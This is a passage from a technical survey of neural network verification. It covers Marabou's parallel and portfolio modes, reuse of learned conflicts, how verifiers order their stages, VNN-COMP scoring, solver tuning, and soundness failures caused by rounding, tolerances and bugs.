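Dividing by input raised the number of solved ACAS Xu queries from 141 to 175. On the image networks, it lowered the number solved from 326 to 241, even though Marabou had eight times as many cores. With hundreds of inputs, each piece is almost as hard as the original, so the workers repeat nearly the same search, time out and start again on more pieces, while the sequential version can spend the whole hour on a single search.

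The losses on image networks were all in UNSAT queries, which need a proof for every piece. On MNIST, dividing by input reduced the number of UNSAT answers from 140 to 78 but increased the number of counterexamples from 11 to 19. A counterexample in any piece is enough to answer SAT, so even a poor partition can help by making the workers search different parts of the region.

Dividing a query can also speed up the search for counterexamples by a factor greater than the number of cores. On TinyTaxiNet, the sequential version and the version that divides by neuron each found 34 counterexamples. The sequential version took 4,591 seconds in total and the divided version took 433, a speedup of almost 11 on eight cores.

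The parallel versions had more processor time, so the number of solved queries doesn't show whether partitioning saves processor time. ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4 allow a fairer comparison, since every version solved all 90 queries. The table gives total elapsed times for the 84 UNSAT queries.

| Property | Queries | Sequential (s) | By input (s) | By neuron (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 18,254 | 4,900 | 4,569 |
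| 4 | 42 | 6,689 | 1,468 | 2,205 |

Dividing by input was 3.7 times as fast as the sequential version on property 3 and 4.6 times as fast on property 4. But it reserved eight cores for each query, so it took roughly twice as much processor time, including time when cores were idle.

For networks with ten inputs or fewer, the Split-and-Conquer versions used symbolic bound propagation and split on a neuron after one repair instead of 20. Wu and colleagues list these settings only for the parallel versions, so some of the gain on ACAS Xu may not come from parallelism. They chose the settings by trying different values on a small subset of the benchmarks, which may have slightly favoured Marabou over Neurify.

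Neurify was much faster on many queries. It proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in 1,438 seconds, while the best combination needed 53,717 seconds for 131. Neurify's average of 11 seconds per query is shorter than Marabou's first time limit of 30 seconds. It divides the input region quickly instead of waiting for a long call to fail. Wu and colleagues suggest that this quick division also explains why Neurify solved very few queries after 1,500 seconds, because the number of regions grows so fast. Neurify also proved fewer queries UNSAT on the image networks, 299 compared with 334 for the best combination.

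### Scaling to more than a hundred workers

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran Split-and-Conquer on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that can run many short programs at once. They used gg, a platform that breaks a computation into tasks. Each task runs Marabou on one part of the query with a time limit, and returns either an answer or new tasks for smaller parts.

The test used five of the hardest UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu that Marabou could solve within two hours on four cores. Wu and colleagues divided them by input, with an initial timeout of 5 seconds and F = 1.5, and varied the number of workers from 4 to 1,000. N grew with the number of workers, from 4 pieces per timeout with four workers to 16 with 128 or more. They ran each query three times in the cloud and took the median time.

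The cloud version took about as long as Marabou on a single machine with up to 16 workers, the range in which the two could be compared. The cloud version's average time kept falling at a steady rate beyond 100 workers, and the improvement slowed only when runs were down to a few minutes.

Part of this slowdown may come from the time limits. A subquery that the solver reaches only after six successive timeouts can't start until 104 seconds into the run, regardless of the number of workers. Splitting the query into more subqueries at the start would avoid some of these timeouts, but it would also create many unnecessary subqueries in easy regions.

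The results cover only five queries on networks with five inputs. Hard UNSAT queries also suit this kind of test because they have enough work to keep many processors busy. Wu and colleagues left the division of queries by neuron at this scale to future work, so it is unclear whether image networks would benefit as much.

### Current defaults and portfolio mode

The defaults in Marabou 2.0 fit the 2020 results. According to Wu and colleagues (2024), Split-and-Conquer divides a query by input only when the network has ten inputs or fewer, and otherwise divides it by neuron. The 2020 benchmarks had either 5 inputs or at least 128, so they support using different methods for small and large numbers of inputs but don't show that ten is the best threshold.

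A query with few inputs can still involve a large network. Researchers have used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by connecting several copies of its controller, one for each time step, and checking whether the robot can return to its starting state. The only input is the starting state, so Split-and-Conquer can search different sets of starting states in parallel.

The documentation for Marabou's Python interface lists defaults of four workers, a first time limit of 5 seconds, four pieces after each timeout and F = 1.5. The query starts as a single part, so three of the four workers are idle until the first call finishes or times out. These values may have changed, since Isac (2026), in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, calls the documentation outdated. Isac also notes that Split-and-Conquer does not work with Marabou's option to produce proofs of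 UNSAT answers.

Marabou 2.0 also has a portfolio mode, in which every worker solves the same undivided query with a different random seed. The seed affects the search because DeepSoI, Marabou's default search procedure, makes some choices at random. When one worker finishes, Marabou returns its answer and stops the others. If four workers would take 40, 100, 200 and 300 seconds, the user waits 40 seconds and the run uses 160 seconds of processor time.

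Portfolio mode doesn't need a good split, but because it doesn't divide the work, it saves almost no time if all four workers need about 300 seconds. It is therefore most promising when running times vary a lot between seeds, as they may on SAT queries.

The runtime tests in the 2024 paper used one core per query, so they do not measure either parallel mode. In the 2020 experiment, always picking the faster of Neurify and the best Marabou version for each query would have solved considerably more queries than Marabou alone, which is some indirect evidence for portfolios. But Neurify and Marabou use different algorithms, which probably complement each other better than copies of Marabou with different seeds do.

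### Reusing conflicts between queries

When a solver call times out, Split-and-Conquer discards everything the solver learned in it, although some of it would still be true for the smaller subqueries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep some of this information. When the solver proves that a combination of neuron phases cannot occur in any counterexample, it stores the combination as a conflict. In later queries, it can skip any subquery that contains that combination.

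Suppose Marabou starts on the whole square in the running example by splitting on neurons. It proves that the part with neuron 1 inactive is UNSAT, and then does the same for the part with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. It runs out of time before it examines the part where both are active. The stored conflicts are:

- neuron 1 inactive
- neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive

The algorithm now cuts the square at x1 = 0 and passes both conflicts to each half. The first conflict forces neuron 1 to be active, and the second then forces neuron 2 to be active. The solver can fix both neurons before it splits on either. In both halves y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so each half is UNSAT.

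A conflict remains valid for a new query if the new query is a refinement of the old one. Both must use the same network, the new input region must lie inside the old one, and the new query must accept only outputs that the old one accepted. If the new query had a counterexample with the forbidden phases, the same input would be a counterexample to the old query with those phases, which the solver has already ruled out.

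The conflicts above also hold for the stricter query y ≥ 2.9, but not for the looser query y ≥ 1.9. At x1 = 0.95 and x2 = −1, for example, neuron 1 is inactive and y is 1.95, so reusing "neuron 1 inactive" as a conflict for y ≥ 1.9 would rule out a real counterexample.

When the algorithm divides a query by input, each piece refines the part it came from, but not its neighbours. A piece can therefore inherit conflicts from the larger regions that contain it, but workers on neighbouring pieces cannot simply exchange the conflicts they find. If the algorithm divides by neuron instead, a worker could add the phases that define its piece to each conflict. The extended conflict would be valid for the whole query, so the workers could share it, though Elsaleh and colleagues do not test this.

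Marabou passes the conflicts to CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean logic. At each state of the search, after the usual bound propagation, CaDiCaL checks the phases that Marabou has fixed against all the stored conflicts. If the phases contradict the conflicts, Marabou discards the subquery. Otherwise, CaDiCaL may find further neurons whose phases follow from the conflicts, and Marabou fixes those phases too.

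Elsaleh and colleagues tested this with input splitting on queries about a neural controller for docking a spacecraft. The queries came from a procedure that trains a second network to certify the controller's behaviour and uses a verifier to look for states where the certificate fails. Marabou solved 189 of the 680 queries (unrelated to the 680 in the 2020 experiment) without any input splits, leaving 491 for the comparison. Each query started with a time limit of 5 seconds. After a timeout, Marabou halved the widest input range and multiplied the limit by 1.5, with an overall limit of 1,200 seconds.

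| Version | Queries solved (of 491) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 489 | 84.1 |
| With reuse | 491 | 43.9 |

Reusing conflicts almost halved the average time, a speedup of 1.92. This average leaves out 189 easy queries that took at most 5 seconds each, and including them would lower the speedup to no less than about 1.88. The two timeouts account for at most 2,400 of the roughly 19,700 seconds saved, so most of the saving came from other queries.

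The gain is surprisingly large given how few conflicts Marabou found. On average, it recorded 7.9 conflicts per query, which led it to discard a subquery or fix a neuron only 1.7 times. A single conflict can still save a lot of work if it involves few neurons. A conflict with k phases excludes 1/2^k of all phase patterns, so one with two phases excludes a quarter. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so that it can keep the encoded network between queries instead of rebuilding it. This change may account for some of the gain, since it is unclear whether the version without reuse also had it.

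The procedure in this experiment solves the pieces one after another, so the results measure the effect of reusing conflicts on input splitting, not on parallel solving. Reuse should be compatible with parallel solving, because a piece inherits conflicts only from calls that have already ended. Each worker would have to load those conflicts before it started.

Other sequences of queries benefit less. To find the largest perturbation for which a network is robust, a verifier can run a binary search over the size δ. Each query refines those with a larger δ, so it can reuse conflicts only from them. If the verifier finds a counterexample at δ = 0.05, proves robustness at 0.025 and then tries 0.0375, it can use only the conflicts from 0.05. On 1,000 MNIST images, reuse increased the number of completed searches from 160 to 185 and reduced the mean time from 316 to 234 seconds.

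Elsaleh and colleagues also used the method to find small sets of pixels that are enough to guarantee a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that Marabou could reuse. For those images, the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Storing conflicts sometimes slowed Marabou slightly during the first 20 seconds, but after that Marabou usually reduced the sets faster with reuse than without it.

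When Marabou proves a subquery UNSAT, it currently stores the complete list of phases at that point as a conflict, even if only some are needed for the proof. Finding shorter conflicts would take more computation. Davis and Wu's lemmas, described earlier, can shorten conflicts within a single query. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening to future work and suggest that the stored conflicts could also help Marabou choose which neuron to split next.

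## Choosing the order of techniques and the time for each

Most verifiers run their fastest techniques first, so that the slow ones have to handle only the queries that remain. The usual sequence is:

1. Search for a counterexample.
2. Compute bounds by propagation.
3. Tighten the bounds that matter most.
4. Run a complete search.

### What each stage leaves for the next

A counterexample search can only return SAT. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the input region, computes how each input affects the output, and moves all the inputs a small step towards a violation. If an input leaves the region, PGD moves it back to the boundary. After a fixed number of steps, it starts again from another point.

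In the running example, the query y ≥ 1.9 is SAT. PGD climbs to y = 2 from any starting point in three quarters of the square. In the remaining quarter, both neurons are inactive, so y is constant and PGD can't move. With five random starts, the chance that all land in the flat quarter is about 1 in 1,000. Random sampling without gradients also works, but only 2.6% of the square violates the property, so it takes 39 samples on average. The query y ≥ 2.75 has no counterexample, so any time spent searching for one is wasted.

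Propagated bounds can only prove that a query is UNSAT. On the example, they give y ≤ 3, which would prove y < 3.5 but doesn't prove y < 2.75. Even when they don't prove the property, later stages can reuse the bounds on the hidden neurons. A failed counterexample search usually produces nothing similar for later stages to reuse.

Tightening leaves fewer unstable neurons for the complete search. But it wastes time on neurons that hardly affect the output. It also wastes time on easy queries, as in the MIP experiments described earlier. The complete search comes last and can use all the remaining time.

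SuperSimple, a tool entered in VNN-COMP 2026, stops after the second stage. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the query. According to Ladner and colleagues, it is meant to show how many competition queries can be settled with methods this simple. It came ninth of 13 without using a graphics processor. It finished two places ahead of the complete verifier nnenum, partly because SuperSimple entered all 30 benchmarks and nnenum entered only 12.

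### When an early stage saves time

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a 5-second stage settles 60% of queries and that a complete solver takes 100 seconds on average for the rest. The expected time per query is

5 + 0.4·100 = 45 seconds

compared with 100 seconds if every query goes straight to the solver. On these assumptions, the stage saves time if it settles more than 5% of queries.

This assumes that the solver needs 100 seconds on both groups of queries, but the queries that a quick stage can settle are often easy for the solver too. The table keeps the solver's overall average at 100 seconds but changes how that time is divided between the two groups.

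| Solver's mean time on the 60% (s) | Solver's mean time on the other 40% (s) | Expected time without the stage (s) | Expected time with the stage (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| 10 | 235 | 100 | 99 |
| 5 | 242.5 | 100 | 102 |

A stage that takes c seconds per query and settles a share p of the queries saves an average of p·t − c seconds per query, where t is the solver's average time on the queries that the stage settles. The same calculation applies to the stage's time limit. Adding one second to the limit is worthwhile only if the stage then settles at least another 1% of all queries, assuming the solver would need 100 seconds on each of those.

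The best order for the first two stages depends on how long each takes and what share of queries it settles. Let the counterexample search take a seconds per query and settle a share p of the queries, and let computing the bounds take b seconds and settle a share q. The search settles only SAT queries and the bounds settle only UNSAT queries, so the two groups don't overlap. The expected time per query is a + (1 − p)·b if the search goes first and b + (1 − q)·a if the bounds go first, so searching first is faster when a/p is smaller than b/q.

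If the search takes 2 seconds and settles 20% of queries, and the bounds take 3 seconds and settle 40%, the average time per query is 4.4 seconds with the search first and 4.2 seconds with the bounds first. This difference is tiny compared with the time a slow solver takes. Agate, another entrant in 2026, avoided the choice by running its counterexample search and its branch and bound in parallel.

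The shares depend heavily on where the queries come from. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2025, 42% of the answers from alpha-beta-CROWN were counterexamples, so searching for them first made sense. But the competition's vision-transformer benchmark excludes queries for which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and queries that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A verifier that repeats either method on this benchmark will settle very little and use up some of the 100 seconds allowed for each query.

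### How four verifiers arrange the stages

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, follows the sequence closely. In 2025 it first ran the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If it found no counterexample, it computed a set containing every value the network could produce. It began with a loose approximation, then used a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. On the example, the exact analysis would have to treat the four phase patterns separately.

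NNV's developers adapted this sequence to each benchmark and sometimes started with the exact method. NNV found 354 counterexamples in the main track, compared with 1,082 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Sampling without gradients may be one reason for the gap, but the tools differ in many other ways.

In its complete search, PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller networks and problems, and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. Marabou's parallel mode makes a similar choice based on the number of inputs. These criteria can lead to different choices for the same network. For example, one competition benchmark contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so splitting on inputs could suit them despite their size.

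Alpha-beta-CROWN can also finish a query in two ways, with branch and bound or, for smaller networks, with the MIP solver mentioned earlier. Both use the bounds from its propagation stage.

NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning, even across the competition's wide range of benchmarks. Its second place in 2025 shows that one set of defaults can compete with tools tuned for each benchmark. The defaults may not work as well elsewhere, since many benchmarks return from year to year and the developers may have chosen the defaults with them in mind. NeuralSAT fell to fourth in 2026, but both competition reports list the same version of its code, so the drop may reflect new competitors and benchmarks more than any change in the tool.

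### What the competition ranking measures

The people who propose a VNN-COMP benchmark set a time limit for each query, and these limits should add up to no more than six hours. Each team chooses one of three types of cloud machine that cost about the same, and the organisers run the tools. Teams also choose their own settings, and in 2025 they had to do so before the organisers published the final test sets.

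The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so each benchmark counts equally however many queries it contains. In 2026 one benchmark had 12 queries and another had 1,080. If the best tool solves every query in both, each answer is worth 8.3 points on the first and 0.09 on the second.

The table shows the main track in 2025, which had 16 benchmarks, and each tool's place in 2026. Vibecheck, a new entrant, came second in 2026.

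| Tool | Place, 2025 | Score, 2025 | Benchmarks entered, 2025 | Queries solved, 2025 | Place, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 1,566.9 | 16 | 2,575 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,430.2 | 16 | 2,437 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,228.4 | 15 | 2,092 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 987.2 | 14 | 1,872 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 15 | 1,101 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 11 | 1,596 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 593.3 | 9 | 1,439 | 12 |

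In 2025 nnenum solved almost 500 more queries than NNV but ranked below it, partly because nnenum entered fewer benchmarks. The two tools swap places if the organisers allow a tolerance of one millionth when they check counterexamples.

These scores compare whole tools. Two tools may differ in their bounds, splitting rules, hardware, settings and supported layer types, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the contribution of any one technique. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, which is good evidence for the combination but not for its individual parts.

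Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, combines bound propagation, two kinds of set-based analysis, MIP solving, slope optimisation and branch and bound. It placed second, but that result can't show which of these techniques it needs. Finding out would take an experiment that removes one technique at a time, like the one Tjeng and colleagues ran on their MIP verifier.

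The rules also give no bonus for speed. With a 100-second limit, a tool that answers in 90 seconds scores the same as one that answers in 2. A team can therefore add a 5-second stage to every query at almost no risk to its score, but a user with thousands of easy queries would wait an extra 5 seconds for each one. The risk to the score is greater when the limit is short. On a 2025 text-classification benchmark with a 20-second limit, such a stage would use a quarter of the time.

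### Verifiers that solve different queries

A ranking can also hide that a lower-placed tool solves queries the winner can't. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured this for eight complete verifiers with default settings. The queries concerned the robustness of 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images per network and an hour per query. The table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling layers at a perturbation limit of 0.012, with 2,500 queries per row.

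| Networks and hardware | Best single verifier | Solved by the best | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, processor only | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10, processor only | Neurify | 915 | 972 |
| MNIST, graphics processor | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, graphics processor | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 |

Picking the best verifier for each query would solve 1% to 6% more queries than using the best single verifier for all of them. Using the wrong verifier for a whole dataset leaves far more queries unsolved. BaDNB was the best on CIFAR-10 with a graphics processor but solved only 1,188 MNIST queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 1,828 on CIFAR-10.

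Many of these differences come from technical problems rather than search speed. König attributes BaDNB's failures on MNIST largely to unsupported network structures or other technical errors. Neurify couldn't read some networks because of their input format. A user can find such problems in minutes by trying each tool on one query.

Two verifiers running side by side solved modestly more queries than one verifier given the same total processor time. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST queries, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet with a full hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

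The size of the perturbation also mattered. König repeated the MNIST experiment at nine perturbation limits from 0.004 to 0.04. Overall, Marabou solved 9,457 queries and VeriNet solved 15,800. But Marabou solved 784 queries that no other processor-only verifier solved, compared with 411 for VeriNet. Marabou's relative performance also improved as the perturbations grew, so someone who tested only small ones could easily have dismissed it.

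König also reanalysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022, where the developers had tuned their tools. Among the verifiers that used graphics processors, alpha-beta-CROWN dominated in every category, but Marabou solved 36 queries on convolutional networks that no other tool solved. König suggests that the competition's results showed less variety because it used fewer networks (17 for local robustness, compared with 79 in the thesis). Tuning could also explain this, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

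A verifier could also save time by abandoning runs that are unlikely to finish. König trained a model to use features of the query and the verifier to predict whether a run would reach its time limit. Exact running times proved difficult to predict, but König reports that predicting timeouts led to much more efficient use of computing time. A staged verifier could use the same prediction to determine when to start its next stage, though König did not test this.

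### Configuring the solver

A MIP solver has many settings, and most verifiers leave them at their defaults. König tuned 62 of Gurobi's parameters for two verifiers, MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues) and Venus. Venus combines MIP solving with domain splitting and uses dependencies between neurons to reduce the search.

The tuning program, SMAC, tries a configuration, measures its running time, and fits a statistical model to choose which configuration to try next. It did not find a single configuration that was clearly better than the default on average. One configuration was 500 times faster than the default on one query but timed out on another that the default could solve.

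König therefore used Hydra to build a portfolio of up to four configurations. Hydra credits a new configuration only for queries on which it beats the existing portfolio, so weak results elsewhere don't count against it. The verifier then runs the configurations in parallel, much as Marabou's portfolio mode does. Building each portfolio took 192 hours, plus time for validation.

The next table compares each portfolio with the default Gurobi configuration. Both had the same total processor time per query, up to 38,400 seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus. The mean times count a timeout as ten times the limit and leave out queries that no version solved. The hard MNIST network is a robustly trained classifier that König chose for its long solving times.

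| Verifier and network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Penalised mean, default (s) | Penalised mean, portfolio (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, hard MNIST network | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 | 8,478 |
| MIPVerify, second MNIST network | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 | 1,844 |
| Venus, hard MNIST network | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 | 636 |
| Venus, second MNIST network | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 | 272 |
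| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 | 443 |

The portfolios reduced timeouts in every row, although only by one query on ACAS Xu. The penalty for timeouts makes the reported speedups larger. For Venus on the hard network, König reports a factor of 10.3, but counting each timeout as the time limit, without the penalty, would reduce the means to roughly 1,310 and 430 seconds, a factor of about 3. Saving about 880 seconds per query, the portfolio would make up for its 192 hours of tuning after about 800 queries.

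König reports a factor of 4.7 for MIPVerify on the hard network, but this compares the portfolio with Gurobi running on 32 cores. The table uses the better single-core baseline, which reduces the factor to 2.4. With the same total processor time, Gurobi timed out on 21.29% of queries on 32 cores and 17.66% on one core. Giving each query one core and running many at once may therefore be better for a large batch of queries.

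### Settings that fail on other queries

Each of König's portfolios was tested on the benchmark it was tuned on. The test queries for the MNIST networks used new images but the same network, so the results don't show whether a portfolio tuned on one network would help on another. Even on the same network, the tuned MIPVerify portfolio timed out on 108 queries that the single-core default had solved, though it solved 378 on which the default had timed out.

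Tuning also needs queries that the verifier can already solve. MIPVerify with default settings timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu queries, so König left it out of that experiment. If nearly every configuration times out, the tuning program cannot identify the better ones.

Competition settings carry a similar risk. The alpha-beta-CROWN team publishes its competition version only for reproducing the results, and directs users to the main version for everything else. Kaulen and colleagues include reduced tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

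A user can reduce the risk by tuning on a sample of their own queries, with the perturbation sizes and time limits they plan to use, and then testing the settings on other queries. Keeping the default configuration in the portfolio also helps, because it can still solve queries when the tuned settings fail. It will have less processor time than it would alone, so it may run out of time on queries that need nearly the whole time limit.

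## Whether the preprocessed query still proves the original property

Preprocessing and splitting replace the original query with different ones, and the verifier's proof applies only to those. The proof carries over to the original property if no step removed a counterexample.

### What each step must preserve

Each kind of step has its own condition:

- Bounds must contain every value that the neuron can take in the input region. Bounds that also use the negated property only have to contain the values that occur at counterexamples.
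- The parts of a split must together cover the whole query.
- A rewrite must produce a query that is satisfiable exactly when the original was.

A rewritten query can have extra variables and still meet the last condition. For a constraint m = max(b, c), Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou 2.0 adds d = m − b and e = m − c, requires both to be at least 0, and splits the search into the cases d ≤ 0 and e ≤ 0. Every solution of the original query gives suitable values for d and e. Conversely, in any solution of the rewritten query, m is at least as large as both b and c and equal to one of them, so it is their maximum.

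A faulty preprocessing step can add false solutions or remove real ones. If it adds false solutions, the solver may return a counterexample that doesn't violate the property, which the user can discover by running the original network on it. If it removes real solutions, the solver may return UNSAT even though the property is false, and the user has no counterexample to check.

In the running example, suppose a bug gives z1 an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 2. This excludes the input (1, 1), where z1 is 2. If the property is that a1 stays below 1.75, then (1, 1) is a counterexample, because a1 is also 2 there. But the verifier concludes that a1 is at most 1.5 and returns UNSAT.

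The same bug is harder to notice on the main query, y ≥ 2.75. With limits of −2 and 1.5, the upper line for neuron 1 becomes a1 ≤ (3/7)·(z1 + 2), and the linear bound on y falls from 3 to about 2.86. This looks like successful tightening, and the final answer will still be right because the query is UNSAT.

Running the network on random inputs can expose such a bug. About 3% of the square has z1 above 1.5, so 100 random inputs have a 96% chance of including at least one such point. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, compares sampled runs with its computed bounds in this way. The check is much weaker for image networks because a neuron reaches its extreme values only when nearly all of its inputs are close to their limits, which almost never happens when 784 pixels are sampled at random.

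### Rounding and solver tolerances

A bound can also be wrong because of rounding. Single-precision floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they cannot represent 16,777,217, which is 2^24 + 1. A verifier that adds 1 to an upper bound of 16,777,216 therefore gets 16,777,216 again, which is 1 too low. Rounding errors are far smaller for numbers of ordinary size, but any upper bound below the true maximum is invalid.

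Outward rounding prevents this. At every operation, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which widens the bounds slightly but keeps the exact value inside them. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, though in 2026 they limited the claim to runs on a CPU.

LP and MIP solvers also accept constraints that are violated by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the true maximum of a neuron's z is 0.0000005 and the solver reports 0. The verifier then treats the neuron as inactive and removes its ReLU. This changes the neuron's output by at most 0.0000005, so it matters only if the later weights are very large or the property holds by a similarly tiny margin.

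Big-M constants can magnify a solver's tolerance. If the solver accepts t = 0.00001 as zero and the encoding uses u = 1,000,000, the inequality a ≤ u·t allows an output of 10 from a neuron that is supposed to be inactive. With u = 2, it allows only 0.00002. This error adds false solutions, so the likely result is a counterexample that fails when the user checks it.

A verifier can allow for small numerical errors by proving a slightly stronger property. If it proves y < 2.74 and the total error is at most 0.01, then y < 2.75 still holds. This method requires a reliable estimate of the error and doesn't protect against programming mistakes.

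### The network as executed

The proofs so far concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that a deployed network rounds its results, and that its output can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce.

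In double precision, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 2^53. The order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, the exact result. A verifier with outward rounding gets the interval [0, 2] from the first order, which contains both results. From the second order it gets [1, 1], which is correct for the network in exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 that a computer using the first order would produce.

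Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation with outward rounding gives bounds that contain the deployed network's actual output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. The guarantee fails if the order is unknown or varies between runs. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the worst case, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness because they evaluate their final expressions with interval arithmetic, in an order that the verifier chooses.

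The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the network processes at once. To measure the effect, Szász and colleagues built MNIST classifiers that magnify numerical differences. One of them, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

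They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images per network. The table shows how many configurations allowed for the changed output.

| What changes the output | Configurations that allowed for it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Precision (32 or 64 bits) | 0 |
| Order of addition, easy case | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 |

No configuration was practically sound, including those of MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. The hardest case uses an order of addition that is possible but did not occur in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran the networks. They also designed their networks to exaggerate the problem, so the results don't show how often it affects an ordinary classifier. But someone who knew how a network would be deployed could exploit such differences.

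Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that building one would require strong assumptions about the deployment. The easiest case is a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order, with a verifier that follows that order. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.

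### Rechecking counterexamples

A SAT answer is easy to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that one can run the counterexample through the network. The check should use the original network file, not the preprocessed query, so that it also covers the step that translates the solution back into the original variables.

An error after the search can make many results incorrect. At VNN-COMP 2026, a last-minute bug in how Agate processed counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 of its results as incorrect, and it received no credit for any SAT answer.

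Even this check depends on tolerances. On the example's square, the query y ≥ 2.00005 is UNSAT because y never exceeds 2. If the checker allowed inputs to lie outside the region by 0.0001, the input x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 0 would give y = 2.0002 and count as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could be right under the rules.

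Since 2026, VNN-COMP has required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. It computes the output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool avoids a penalty, but the result does not count as evidence against tools that answered UNSAT. The input (1, 0) is such a case for y ≥ 2.00005, so tools that give opposite answers can still both avoid a penalty. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise because the reference output is itself rounded.

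### Why agreement between tools is not enough

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If every error were detected, guessing would gain points on average only for a tool that was right more than 93.75% of the time. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they count an UNSAT answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If the chance of that is below 1 in 16 for a given query, a false UNSAT answer gains points on average.

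The penalty's effect is also limited, because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. In 2026 NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 text-classification queries, but 86 penalties brought its total to −3,270 points. Its score was therefore zero, and further errors on that benchmark would not have lowered it.

A verifier can give correct answers even if its method is unsound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and returns UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation. This range can be too narrow, so the method breaks the condition on bounds, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. In 2026 it still received credit for 115 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, with no penalties. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it lost more points from two penalties than it gained from 19 correct answers.

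Several tools can also make the same mistake. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this with queries whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the allowed region while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. This left 206 queries for which UNSAT is certainly wrong.

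Most verifiers gave no false proofs on most networks. The table shows the exceptions, with alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT splitting on neurons.

| Networks | Planted counterexamples | False proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN | False proofs, NeuralSAT | False proofs, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, two networks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tanh activation, one network | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformers, two networks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

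PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither supported the vision transformers. None of the tools gave a false proof on the ReLU networks without pooling or transformer layers.

The errors in alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from the way auto_LiRPA, the library they used to compute bounds, handled average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that the distance between windows equals their width, and when the two differed, it silently computed invalid bounds. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how Marabou worked with Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

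An error of this kind initially went unnoticed in VNN-COMP 2023. On a vision-transformer benchmark, Marabou reported proofs for every query where no tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver.

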